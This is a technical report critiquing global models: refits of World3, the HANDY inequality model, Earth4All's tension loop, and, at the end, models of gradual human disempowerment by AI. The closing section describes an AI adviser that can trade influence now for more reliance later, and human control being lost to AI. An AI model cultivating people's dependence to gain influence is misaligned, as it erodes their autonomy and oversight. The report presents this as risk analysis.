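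A return that stays high would not rule out a later collapse. Turner also ran World3 with extraction costs that stay low until about 10 percent of the resources remain. In that run, industry grew for longer and then fell more steeply, from about 2030, because the economy had used up more of the stock before extraction costs rose.

When costs should start to rise depends on the size of the original stock. In World3, they begin to increase when the remaining share falls to 60 percent. If energy use grows by 2 percent a year from Turner's figures for 2000, that happens around 2025 with his low estimate of the stock and around 2070 with his high one. Cheap energy in the 2030s would count against the low estimate but not the high one.

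The technology run's assumptions can already be checked against data. According to Herrington, the run requires pollution emissions to be 10 percent below their 2000 level by 2020 and 48 percent below it by 2040. She considered this unrealistic because carbon dioxide emissions had been rising. If greenhouse gases are the right proxy, emissions were still rising in 2025, when they grew by 380 million tonnes globally, according to a Club of Rome figure from September 2026. On this evidence, the technology run describes the present world poorly, even though its curves fitted best up to 2020.

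The double-resources run predicts that pollution will damage harvests and that society will spend more and more on farming to compensate. Evidence for this would be yields that stagnate or fall while farmers use more fertiliser, water and machinery, in many regions at once and over many years. Food per person would be a late indicator, because extra spending can hide the damage for some time.

The rate of decline would eventually distinguish a gentle adjustment from a collapse, but this would take years. If industrial output peaked and then fell by 1 percent a year, as in a gentle adjustment, or by 3 percent, as in the early part of a collapse, the two paths would take nine years to differ by 20 percent, the tolerance that both Turner and Herrington allow. By then, output on the steeper path would have fallen 24 percent from its peak.

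## What refitting World3 to data shows

Turner and Herrington measured how far finished runs of World3 were from the data. In refitting, or calibration, researchers instead change the model's parameters until a run comes as close to the data as possible. A refitted run nearly always fits better than the run it started from, because the search keeps only changes that reduce the error, so a better fit is weak evidence that the model is right. More useful tests are whether the fitted values are plausible and whether the refitted run matches later data that the search never used.

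### Pasqualino's refit for 1995 to 2012

Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, refitted World3-03 to six series: industrial output, service output, population, the birth rate, life expectancy and arable land. They had no reliable global measure of nonrenewable resources or persistent pollution, so they first switched off resource use and pollution. They then dropped the parameters that hardly affected the fit and adjusted the remaining 16 in three groups (economy, farming and population), repeating this until the values settled. When they switched resource use and pollution back on and fitted again, most of the values barely changed.

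The team took this stability as a sign that the fit was robust. The stability also means that data from these years contain almost no information about the limits, because neither limit had much effect on the model before 2012. The team therefore made no forecast and did not assess overshoot.

The largest changes were in services. In the refitted model, each unit of service capital produces over 70 percent more than in the double-resources run, and services receive about twice the investment. But a given amount of service output lengthens lives only a little more than half as much. Pasqualino and colleagues attribute this to the growth of finance, which adds to service output but provides no health care.

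They also concluded that society had invested more in reducing pollution than the model assumed. They inferred this from the industrial capital-output ratio, which rose from 3 to 3.64 in the refit. Cleaner technology raises this ratio in World3-03, but their data included neither industrial capital nor pollution. By the growth formula used earlier, a ratio of 3.64 lowers the growth of industrial capital from 3.9 to 2.0 percent a year. Shortening the capital lifetime from 14 years to 11, or reinvesting 29 percent of output instead of 35, would have the same effect. The refit therefore shows that industry grew more slowly than in the double-resources run, but it doesn't establish that clean technology was the reason.

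### How Nebel and colleagues searched for a better fit

Nebel and colleagues refitted the same version of the model over a longer period and did make a forecast. They chose 35 parameters that the search could change, and eight data series covering the last 50 years, or 30 for services. They compared population, human welfare and ecological footprint with the data directly. The other five series have different units from the model's variables, so the team smoothed them and compared yearly growth rates:

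$$\text{growth rate in year } t = \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{x_{t-1}}$$

This removes the need for a scaling constant but discards information about levels. For resources, the team used the growth of fossil fuel consumption, which does not directly show how much fuel was in the ground to begin with.

The search went as follows:

1. Start with the parameter values of the double-resources run.
2. Vary one parameter between 50 and 150 percent of its value on a grid of 60 steps, run the model each time, and hold all the other parameters fixed. Do this for each parameter.
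3. Keep the set of values with the lowest total error and begin the next round from it.
4. Narrow the range around the best value found so far, or extend it if the best value lies beyond its edge.
5. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when another round hardly reduces the error.

Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds. Because each step changes only one parameter, the search can miss a better set that requires changing two at once.

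The error for each of the eight series is a normalized root-mean-square deviation (NRMSD), where lower is better. The total error is a weighted average of these eight errors. The team set the weights by how accurate it considered the data.

| Series | Weight | Standard run | Double-resources run | Refitted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
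| Food per person | 0.7 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Resources | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Total, as published | | 0.3318 | 0.3474 | 0.2719 |

The total weighted error fell by 18 percent from the standard run to the refitted run. (Recalculating the totals from the published weights and errors gives 0.338 and 0.281, a fall of 17 percent.) Most of the improvement came from industry, pollution and services. The fit for food and resources became slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. Minimising a single total allows such losses whenever gains elsewhere outweigh them.

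The errors for the growth rates are also large in absolute terms. A model that predicted no change in food per person would have an error of 1 if the real growth rate were constant, and somewhat more if it varied. The refitted run has an error of 1.11, so it may be no better than predicting no change.

The standard run fits slightly better than the double-resources run here, whereas Herrington found the opposite. The ranking here is due to industrial output alone. Without that series, the double-resources run fits better under the same weights and errors.

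Nebel and colleagues tested two other sets of weights. Both gave a higher total error, which the team took as support for its own choice. But totals with different weights are not comparable. Setting every weight to 1 would change the total for the same refitted run to 0.48.

### Implausible values among the fitted parameters

The largest change that Nebel and colleagues report is in the average lifetime of industrial capital, which rises 662 percent, from a default of 2 years to 15.24. As shown earlier, the default cannot be 2 years. With the 14 years that Wolfram gives, the increase is 9 percent. This smaller increase also fits Nebel and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that the parameters of the capital sector did not change much.

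The 2 may come from a neighbouring parameter. Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Agr_Inp* gives 2 years as the default lifetime of agricultural inputs, and Wolfram lists it almost next to the lifetime of industrial capital. The two would be easy to mix up, though nobody has confirmed that this happened. If the error is only in the published table, the refitted run is unaffected and the paper's most striking change disappears. The lifetime then rises from 14 to 15.24 years, which by the growth formula adds a modest amount, about 0.6 percentage points, to the growth rate of industrial capital.

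The rise in labour participation from 0.75 to 1.02 is harder to explain as a mistake in a table. In the equations that WorldDynamics lists, the labour force is the participation fraction multiplied by the number of people aged 15 to 64, so a value of 1.02 makes the labour force 2% larger than the entire working-age population.

The search could reach this value because labour limits output in World3 only when workers are scarce, so the data can at most set a minimum for participation. Nebel and colleagues describe no rule for excluding impossible values.

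Refitting raises the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116 in the published table, although the text gives 111.8. After 50 years, 98 percent of a given year's pollution has taken effect with the 20-year delay, compared with only 14 percent with the 116-year delay. The longer delay makes pollution peak about 50 years later, which is a large part of why pollution plays no role in the refitted collapse.

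The data probably do not support such a long delay. The proxy is carbon dioxide in the air, which can be measured soon after it is emitted, although its effects on the climate take longer. Nebel and colleagues suggest that the choice of proxy may explain the shifted curve, because carbon dioxide does not represent all pollutants and because oceans and plants absorb part of it.

Comparing growth rates makes the problem worse. If emissions grow steadily by 3.9 percent a year, the pollution taking effect each year is about half of current emissions with the default delay, as calculated earlier, but only about 6 percent with a delay of 116 years. It grows by 3.9 percent a year in both cases, so growth rates cannot be used to tell which delay is right, even though the damage to soils and health depends on the level of pollution and would be very different.

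### When different parameters fit the same history

A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. When several sets of parameter values produce the same output for the years with data, those data cannot show which set is right.

More data of the same kind would not determine some of World3's parameters individually. The model calculates industrial pollution by multiplying resource use by three constants: the share of resources that pollutes, an emission factor and a toxicity index. The refit raised these by 3, 10 and 11 percent, which together add 26 percent to industrial pollution. Raising any one of them by 26 percent and leaving the other two unchanged would produce the same run. The fit therefore constrains only the product of the three values in the published table.

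Other parameters have effects that differ in principle but were too similar over the observed period to tell apart. Both refits matched population closely but have different values for several parameters that influence it.

| Parameter | Default | Pasqualino and colleagues | Nebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capital-output ratio | 3 | 3.64 | 3 |
| Years for family size to adjust to income | 20 | 26 to 28 | 13 |
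| Years for health services to take effect | 20 | 21 to 25 | 38 |
| Years to notice a change in life expectancy | 20 | 24 to 28 | 34 |
| Food lost between farm and consumer | 10% | 35% | 10% |

Families adjust to higher incomes more slowly than the default in one refit and faster in the other. The two teams used different periods and data series, so some disagreement is natural. But because the refits move this parameter in opposite directions, its fitted values shouldn't be read as measurements of how families behave. The figure for lost food is better founded, because Pasqualino and colleagues calculated it from estimates of food waste instead of fitting it through the parameter search.

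Disagreements like these matter less for a forecast if the parameters offset one another in the future as they did in the past. Disagreement about the initial resource stock is more serious, because changing the stock can leave the model's simulated past the same and still move the end of growth by decades. The table uses the same simplified arithmetic as before, with resource use growing by 4 percent a year.

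| Initial stock, as a multiple of the standard run's | Extraction costs begin to rise around | Industrial capital stops growing around |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2009 | 2020 |
| 1.3 (Nebel's refit) | 2015 | 2026 |
| 2 | 2025 | 2037 |
| 3 | 2035 | 2047 |

Industry behaves identically in the last two rows until 2025, so even perfect data up to 2022 could not distinguish them. A stock of 1.3 differs from both only after 2015, and by 2022 it would have reduced industrial output by about 9 percent. In this calculation, the evidence for that stock comes from a few years of slower growth that include the pandemic.

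Nebel and colleagues' own tests show how uncertain the fitted stock is. When they started the search from the standard run's stock or from half as much, it settled at almost the same value, slightly below the standard run's. When they started from twice as much, it settled between that value and the starting point, with a slightly lower total error. The fits were of similar quality, but by the arithmetic above, their stocks put the end of growth several years apart.

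The team acknowledges that the search can stop at a local minimum, a set of values better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and that better sets probably exist. It reports that all its refits ended in overshoot and collapse. That makes this pattern look more certain than its date, but every refit, like the million runs of Heath and colleagues, used the same equations.

Costa-Alves and colleagues avoided one of these problems in their 2026 refit by setting the resource stock from data on proved reserves instead of fitting it with the optimiser. Proved reserves have their own weakness, because they grow as companies explore. The team left the model's 53 table functions unchanged, since adjusting their points as well would have risked overfitting, or matching accidents in the data instead of lasting relations. The rising part of the extraction-cost curve was therefore an assumption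 in that refit too.

### The predicted collapse between 2024 and 2030

In the refitted run, resource depletion causes the collapse, as in the standard run. Industrial output peaks higher and slightly earlier, food peaks higher and a few years later, and population follows almost the same path. Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030.

They also write that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon", because resources and pollution are the hardest sectors to compare with data. In their view, the model's relations hold only while the curves are rising, since a collapse would change how society works. They add that it is not entirely clear whether resources or pollution would cause the collapse. Given these reservations, a range of six years is much too narrow, and the refit supports at most the claim that growth might end soon.

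They cite three early signs of a turning point: a fall in human welfare from 2019, a rise in the death rate in 2020, and a fall in the education index from 2021. All three coincide with the pandemic or its immediate aftermath, and the team notes that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term crises. Their industrial data showed slower growth but no downturn.

In a guest blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), Berndt Warm checked the forecast against later events. He entered the published parameters into the same program and reproduced the refitted run, in which industrial output slumps by 2025 at the latest. He found no such slump in the world economy. Vehicle production, his proxy for industry, had peaked in 2017 and was near a second peak in 2025.

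Vehicle production is a narrow proxy for industrial output, and a single blogger's calculation cannot replace a global index. Germany's production index, which Warm also shows, has fallen slowly since 2017 or 2018, so the choice of country or product could change the conclusion. But a worldwide industrial collapse would almost certainly reduce vehicle production. The refitted run was therefore wrong about the start of the decline, although the range of dates it gave for the collapse runs until 2030.

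Warm thinks the pandemic distorted the data from 2020 to 2022 and made the fitted stock too small. He changed only the stock, raising it from 1.3 to 1.55 times the standard run's value to match vehicle production. By the simplified arithmetic, this moves the end of capital growth from about 2026 to about 2031. He then compared three values for the stock and could not tell which was best, because that depends on vehicle production from 2026 to 2028. He still concludes that the world is close to the limit of growth.

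He also looked for independent evidence about the stock using Hubbert linearisation. This method divides each year's fuel production by all production so far, plots the result against production so far, and extends the line until it reaches zero. That point is the estimated total that will ever be produced. Warm got 2.05 trillion tonnes of fossil fuel for the world, and 1.8 trillion when he treated China separately. A refit cannot determine the stock, so an outside estimate is the right kind of evidence. But World3's resource units also cover metals, and Warm admits he does not know how well they correspond to tonnes of fuel.

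Changing the stock did not remove other mismatches. With every value Warm tried, population growth in the model slowed from 2010, while in the data it slowed only after 2017. Food production in the model also slowed from about 2015, but he saw no slowdown in cereals or meat up to 2023.

If world industrial output keeps growing until 2030, the refitted run will have failed, but World3 could still fit that result if the assumed resource stock were larger. A fairer test would be to fix the stock and the extraction-cost curve from outside evidence before the fit, and publish the range of peak dates from all the parameter sets that match the past about equally well.

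## World models with inequality, trust and political variables

Refitting changes World3's numbers but doesn't divide its population into rich and poor or add governments. Because the model averages food over the whole population, it can hide the effect of inequality on life expectancy. In an extreme case, half the world has twice the food it needs to subsist and the other half has none. The average person then has just enough, and World3's food multiplier on life expectancy is 1.0. Separate multipliers for the two halves would be 1.2 and zero, which average 0.6.

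Early in the Limits to Growth debate, a group of technological optimists around Dennis Gabor, supported by the Club of Rome, provisionally found that political and social limits would cause trouble long before physical ones, as Hecox reports. Modelers can examine such limits only if they include equations for social relations, and those need evidence as much as the equations for ore or soil do.

### Two answers from the 1970s

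In their 1974 model, Mesarovic and Pestel divided the world into ten regions, including Japan, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. They recommended "organic growth", in which some regions keep growing while others stop. Hecox thought this appealed to the regions that *The Limits to Growth* seemed to condemn to lasting poverty.

Politics entered their model through the user, who could try out a policy and see its likely results. No equation determined when a government would adopt that policy, so the modellers had no political relation to measure. Hecox complained that they did not explain what would induce policy makers to act. He also noted that the program ran only on a particular machine, which made the findings very hard for others to replicate.

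The second answer came from Argentina, where researchers at the Bariloche Foundation objected to the 1972 book's implications for poor countries. Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) calculated how much growth and what transfer of resources it would take to meet everyone's basic needs, such as food, housing and education, instead of projecting existing trends. Their calculations ran to 2060.

Researchers can test the physical part of such a calculation against data on farming or construction, but the team assumed an egalitarian society because they wanted one. A favourable result would therefore show that physical limits do not rule out a decent life for everyone, but it would not show that any government would pursue one.

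### How HANDY produces a collapse

*Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) includes inequality in its equations. It adapts the predator–prey model from biology, in which wolves multiply while rabbits are plentiful and starve after eating too many. Humans are the predators and nature is the prey. The model adds a store of wealth, which lets people keep consuming after production has fallen, and a second class that lives on what the first produces.

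The four stocks are Commoners ($x_C$), Elites ($x_E$), Nature ($y$) and Wealth ($w$). A dot marks a yearly rate of change:

$$\dot{x}_C = (\beta_C - \alpha_C)\,x_C \qquad\qquad \dot{x}_E = (\beta_E - \alpha_E)\,x_E$$

$$\dot{y} = \gamma y(\lambda - y) - \delta x_C y \qquad\qquad \dot{w} = \delta x_C y - C_C - C_E$$

The birth rates $\beta_C$ and $\beta_E$ are constants, both 3 percent a year in the paper's list of typical values. Nature regrows fastest when it is at half its maximum, $\lambda$. Only commoners extract anything from it, at a rate that depends on the depletion factor $\delta$, and what they extract becomes wealth. Both classes then consume wealth:

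$$C_C = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{w_{th}}\right) s\,x_C \qquad\qquad C_E = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{w_{th}}\right) \kappa s\,x_E$$

Here $s$ is a subsistence salary and $\kappa$ is the inequality factor, the number of subsistence salaries each member of the elite receives. When wealth falls below the threshold $w_{th}$, everyone's consumption shrinks by the same percentage. The death rates $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_E$ are 1 percent a year for anyone who gets at least a subsistence salary, and rise linearly to 7 percent for people who get nothing.

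The same percentage cut in income affects the two classes very differently. With $\kappa = 10$, an elite that loses 90 percent of its income still has enough to live on. The growth rates below follow from the equations and the typical values.

| Wealth, as a share of the threshold | Commoners | Elites, $\kappa = 10$ | Elites, $\kappa = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | +2.0% | +2.0% | +2.0% |
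| 67% | 0 | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| 50% | −1.0% | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| 10% | −3.4% | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| 5% | −3.7% | −1.0% | +2.0% |
| 0.5% | −4.0% | −3.7% | −1.0% |

When wealth is at half the threshold, the number of elites per commoner doubles every 23 years. A growing elite consumes the wealth that a shrinking workforce produces, until the commoners die out and the elites follow. This can happen even while nature remains in good condition. Motesharrei and colleagues call it a Type-L collapse, for loss of labour, and suggest that the disappearance of Maya civilisation in the Yucatán may be an example.

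Their other type, Type N, starts with the exhaustion of nature and can occur without inequality. They showed this by removing the elites and raising $\delta$ in steps from the value that supports the largest lasting population. The second column comes from the paper's formula for carrying capacity.

| $\delta$, as a multiple of the best value | Carrying capacity, as a share of the maximum | Outcome |
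|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Population levels off smoothly |
| 2.5 | 64% | Overshoots, swings and settles |
| 4 | 44% | Repeated cycles of prosperity and collapse |
| 5.5 | 33% | Collapse without recovery |

These behaviour modes resemble those of the island model at the start of the report, with stored wealth providing the delay. More efficient extraction lowers the population that nature can support, because workers deplete the stock below the level at which it regrows fastest.

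The last row is doubtful. Motesharrei and colleagues present HANDY's ability to produce irreversible collapses without a threshold below which nature stops regrowing as an advantage. But in their equation nature's rate of change is proportional to nature itself, so a positive stock can become tiny but never reach zero, and it grows back once few workers are left. Their program advanced in one-year steps, and in a step that long a large workforce can remove more nature than exists, which the exact equations rule out. The permanent collapse may therefore come from the method of calculation. In the equations, recovery would fail only if the population first fell below one person.

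### Criticism of HANDY's social assumptions

Motesharrei and colleagues describe HANDY as a framework for "thought experiments", not a representation of particular cases. They cite many historical collapses in which inequality or strain on resources seems to have played a part, but they did not fit the equations to any of them. Comparisons of model runs with the Maya, with Greece and Rome, and with Easter Island are based only on resemblance. The resemblance to Easter Island is now weak. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) write in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* that recent research has disproved the island's supposed population crash in the 1600s.

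The typical values have odd consequences. The threshold $w_{th}$ equals ten years of normal consumption, so commoners begin to starve while the society still has a decade's supply in store. The birth rate is fixed, so population stops growing only when hunger has raised the death rate to 3 percent a year. As a result, people end up with two thirds of a subsistence salary and live about 33 years on average even in the best egalitarian run, where "best" means the largest population rather than the highest living standard.

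The effect of inequality in HANDY depends on three unmeasured assumptions: $\kappa$ is constant, birth rates do not depend on wealth, and no one moves between classes. If both classes have the same birth rate, they can't both be stable, because any shortage that stops the commoners' growth leaves the elites growing. The paper gives a condition on the birth rates under which an unequal society can reach equilibrium. For $\kappa = 10$ and elite births of 1 percent a year, the lowest rate the condition allows, commoner births have to be 6.4 percent, and commoners then live about 16 years on average. The equations therefore permit a stable unequal society, but it would hardly resemble a modern country.

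The constant $\kappa$ is the most political of the three. Motesharrei and colleagues say it represents the balance of power between the classes, and they intended later versions of the model to determine it. They also include rebellions and revolutions among the causes of the higher death rate. Because $\kappa$ is constant, a revolution in HANDY can kill commoners but cannot change how the society divides its output.

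Later work confirms that these assumptions matter. According to Badoual and colleagues, Akhavan and Yorke let some of the elite become commoners and found that this sometimes prevents a collapse. The growth rates in the table may explain why. During a shortage the elite grows by 2 percent a year, so it stops growing if 2 percent of its members become commoners each year. Tonnelier found that the same parameters can allow both a sustainable equilibrium and cycles of prosperity and scarcity, so a society's starting point can determine which one it reaches.

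Guelpa (2014), in *The HANDY model of human and nature dynamics*, a review for the World Socialist Web Site, pointed to the model's enormous scope, from simple egalitarian groups to contemporary capitalism. The model's four equations leave out machines, investment and falling birth rates, so they are a weak basis for conclusions about contemporary capitalism. HANDY shows that inequality *can* be enough to destroy a society under clearly stated conditions, but whether any real society has met those conditions is a separate empirical question.

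### The 2025 and 2026 extensions

Both recent extensions develop the environmental side of HANDY and remove inequality. Savitsky, Burnett and Beckage (2025), in *Carbon, Climate, and Collapse*, set $\kappa$ to 1 and added a climate model. Emissions are proportional to accumulated wealth, vegetation absorbs carbon, and warming reduces both this absorption and the regrowth of nature. They did not calibrate the model to a particular dataset, but ran it for a thousand years from 1850 with each of 648 combinations of four parameters.

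Every run with emissions ended in collapse, between 2394 and 2850, and only the runs with no emissions reached an equilibrium. Savitsky and colleagues concluded that any net emissions eventually destroy the society, but their results support this only for the carbon intensities (emissions per unit of wealth) they sampled. The lowest values they report are zero and 0.2, while a value of 0.4 gives cumulative emissions similar to today's. Cutting carbon intensity by 90 percent from 0.4 would bring it to 0.04, which lies between the two lowest values.

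In the model, ecosystems that tolerate more warming delay the collapse but lead to a hotter planet, because the society survives longer and emits more. The 1972 team made a similar point about technologies that hide the first signs of a limit.

Badoual and colleagues also used a single class, and added a nonrenewable resource and a limit on how much each person can extract. A lasting population is possible in their model only if

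$$B < h < B + C$$

where $h$ is the most one person can extract from renewable nature in a year, $B$ is what a person consumes at equilibrium and $C$ is nature's capacity to regenerate. People must be able to extract enough to live on, but not so much more that nature cannot keep up. The nonrenewable stock is always empty by then, so it affects the route to the equilibrium but cannot sustain it.

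They then let the population damage nature's capacity. Permanent damage always led to collapse. If the capacity could recover, even after a delay, the population often survived, and late interventions frequently prevented extinction. Ecologists can study whether a particular kind of damage is permanent, so this finding is easier to connect with evidence than HANDY's claims about elites.

### Three income groups in World3

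In *Intégration d'une dimension sociale dans World3*, a master's thesis from Montreal, Kessous (2026) divides World3's population into three income groups and gives each its own level of industrial consumption, which he estimates from data on carbon emissions. He then runs World3's scenarios with different futures for the groups: general enrichment, general impoverishment and a growing middle class.

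Enrichment speeds up the ecological collapse. Impoverishment makes the physical system more resilient but damages essential social functions. Kessous favours a planned, materially poorer world that directs its resources to farming, health, education and research.

The first two futures change how rich the world is as well as how it divides its wealth, so we can learn little from them about inequality itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor person puts 1 unit of pressure on industry, a middle-income person 4 and a rich person 12. The average pressure is 4 if everyone has a middle income, and also about 4 if 73 percent of people are poor and 27 percent are rich. An index that adds up people in this way can't distinguish complete equality from a deep divide. To test the effect of inequality, a modeller would have to hold average income constant, change the spread, and include some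 effect that depends on the spread, such as conflict or mistrust.

Among the model's social relations, the income groups and their consumption are based on data, but only indirectly, because emissions serve as a proxy for industrial goods. The future sizes of the groups are assumptions. Kessous lists the constant consumption levels and the risk of counting some effects twice among the model's main limitations.

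### Tension and trust in Earth4All

Earth4All calculates inequality, whereas the modeller sets it in HANDY and the scenario sets it in Kessous's version. A team that included Jørgen Randers built Earth4All for *Earth for All*, a report to the Club of Rome published in 2022, fifty years after *The Limits to Growth*. Earth4All (2023) made the equations free to download but postponed a fuller report on the model's assumptions and weaknesses. Critics could therefore at least run the program, which most could not do with World3 in 1972.

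*The Earth4All scenarios* (Stoknes, Collste and colleagues) describes a model that distinguishes workers, who live mainly on wages, from owners, who live mainly on income from what they own. It calculates how the two groups share output, and the workers' share rises when labour is scarce. In the model, inequality slows productivity growth, while a capable state speeds it up.

Two indices, for social tension and average wellbeing, connect this economy to politics. Earth4All's *Human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100* describes a loop in which rising inequality and environmental damage increase tension, which reduces governments' capacity to carry out long-term policies. Weakened governments then do less about inequality and the environment, which raises tension again. This reinforcing loop can amplify an improvement as well as a decline. In Earth4All's *Rising inequality risks regional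 collapse and climate catastrophe*, Randers adds trust to the sequence, saying that rising tensions, made worse by climate breakdown, will continue to erode it.

Physical limits constrain growth less in Earth4All than in World3. Scarcity and pollution raise costs, so society has to move some labour and capital from ordinary production into protecting the environment. Stoknes and colleagues expect this to slow economic growth only slightly. The model has no sector for materials, so it has no equivalent of the resource depletion that ends growth in World3's standard run.

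The team compares two scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", governments go on making decisions as they do now. *Modeling human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100 with Earth4All* (Collste, Barbour and colleagues, 2023) reports that tension and environmental pressure rise in this scenario and wellbeing declines. In "Giant Leap", five sets of policies, which the team calls turnarounds, improve wellbeing and reduce environmental pressure.

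This contrast depends on the modellers' choice to drive some of the turnarounds with policy targets. Stoknes and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore only partly explains how policy changes. In the model, a tense and unequal society has trouble adopting long-term policies, yet the Giant Leap begins in such a society. The scenario shows what the policies would do once governments had adopted them, but it has the same gap as Mesarovic and Pestel's 1974 model in explaining how governments would come to adopt them.

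Earth4All concedes that its conclusions also depend on how the wellbeing index weights its components, which include public services, inequality, environmental quality and social tension. Suppose that income and public services improve by 20 percent while inequality, environmental quality and social tension all worsen by 20 percent. Wellbeing rises by 4 percent if income and services together have 60 percent of the weight, and falls by 4 percent if they have 40 percent. The index also counts inequality twice, directly and through the social tension it causes.

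Published tests of the model have concentrated on its policies. Earth4All lists a 2024 sensitivity analysis by Crescenzi and colleagues which, according to its title, finds that fewer policies are enough to reach the Giant Leap. If so, some of the turnarounds add little in the model, which would be useful to a government that cannot pursue them all. But that finding does not show whether the links between inequality, tension and state capacity are right. According to CORDIS's *WorldTrans*, an EU research project plans a wider test of Earth4All and three other models, using a global sensitivity analysis that covers social and technological uncertainties as well as parameters.

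### Measuring the social relations

Stoknes and colleagues name five main data sources for calibrating Earth4All from 1980 to 2020, covering population, national accounts, energy, emissions and general development indicators. They name none for trust or tension. They also list inequality as an area for improvement, because the model cannot yet track standard measures such as the Gini coefficient. The demographic and economic curves therefore have a basis in data, while the loop that distinguishes Earth4All from its predecessors seems to rest mainly on judgement.

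A relationship between two variables can be well measured even when its cause is unknown. Earth4All calculates mortality from income per person, and people live longer in world regions with higher incomes, but Stoknes and colleagues themselves cite evidence that income does not produce health automatically. In nineteenth-century Britain, life expectancy collapsed as people moved to the cities, and it recovered substantially only after working-class movements had won public health programmes. European countries today have higher life expectancy than the United States, although their average incomes are a third lower. If public health systems are the real cause, a model that uses income will miscalculate mortality for any country whose economy grows while its health system decays.

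Public spending raises the same problem. As countries become richer, their governments at first spend a growing share of national income. The team lists three explanations: industrial society destroys older forms of care and the state replaces them, welfare makes capitalism less harsh and reduces conflict, or workers organise and win welfare for themselves. All three fit the same curve of spending against income. But if the third is right, spending could fall in a rich country whose unions had lost their power, and the curve would not show this.

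Precision matters more in a reinforcing loop than in a simple chain. Take an illustrative loop with three links: inequality raises tension, tension weakens the state, and a weaker state allows more inequality. Multiplying the strengths of the three links gives the loop's gain, $g$, the share of an initial rise in inequality that comes back after one round. The returns add up to a total effect of

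$$\frac{1}{1-g}$$

times the initial rise, as long as $g$ is below 1. Above that, inequality grows until something outside the loop stops it.

| Strength of each link | Gain $g$ | Total effect, as a multiple of the initial rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% weaker | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Central estimate | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 10% stronger | 0.80 | 5.0 |

An error of 10 percent in each link is small for a social relation, but it makes the difference between a manageable problem and one nearly three times as large. Vermeulen and De Jongh found something similar in World3's industrial sector. There, historical growth rates at least limited the combined error in the parameters, but nobody has a comparable series for the world's social tension.

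Individual countries have records that could help, such as surveys of trust and counts of strikes and protests. A modeller could estimate each link from cases where inequality changed but little else did, then check the calculated tension against what happened in countries and years not used in the estimate.

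## Testing a stock-and-flow model of human influence under AI

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Like the loop of inequality and tension in Earth4All, it describes social quantities that weaken one another, but there are even fewer data on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued for it without equations in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and other researchers have since written equations for parts of it. The tests that critics applied to World3 help show what such equations could establish.

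### The argument as stocks and loops

The stock in this argument is human influence, meaning how much people's choices still steer an institution or a society. Kulveit and colleagues discuss influence over the economy, culture and the state. People exercise some of it directly, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need people to run them. A company has to offer terms that its workers will accept, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments lose a practical reason to consider people's interests, and the stock of influence falls.

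Reinforcing loops connect the three systems. People who earn less from their work have less money and bargaining power in politics, so laws may come to favour companies that run on AI, and those companies then replace more workers. In an appendix, Kulveit and colleagues trace six flows, one from each system to each of the others. They argue that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

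In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress and include feedback only where it worsens the risks. People who lose jobs or autonomy may organise, strike, sabotage equipment or demand regulation, and each of these responses would be a balancing loop. His examples range from the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the Writers Guild of America, which demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss of human influence.

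The Sussex group made a similar complaint about World3's missing corrective loops. But Kulveit and colleagues did consider a revolt and, as Jedlička acknowledges, assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold it off. The two sides therefore disagree about how strong the balancing loop is, and whether people can still use it after losing much of their influence.

Jedlička's historical cases cannot settle this. He describes the direct impact of machine-breaking as often short-lived and offers his analogies as heuristics, without giving rates or strengths. He also imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies and workers who depend on AI and defend its expansion, which would add another reinforcing loop.

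### Formal models of parts of the argument

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. Existing models cover smaller parts of the problem.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person and one AI adviser. If $x_t$ is the state of a task and $m_t$ the adviser's message, the next state follows the mixture

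$$(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(\cdot \mid x_t) + \varepsilon_t\,D(\cdot \mid x_t, m_t)$$

Here $T_0$ describes what happens when the person acts alone, $D$ describes what happens when the person follows the message, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the person follows it. Reliance grows with use and fades with disuse, so an adviser can give up some influence now to gain more later. The paper calls its rule for reliance a caricature. It also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

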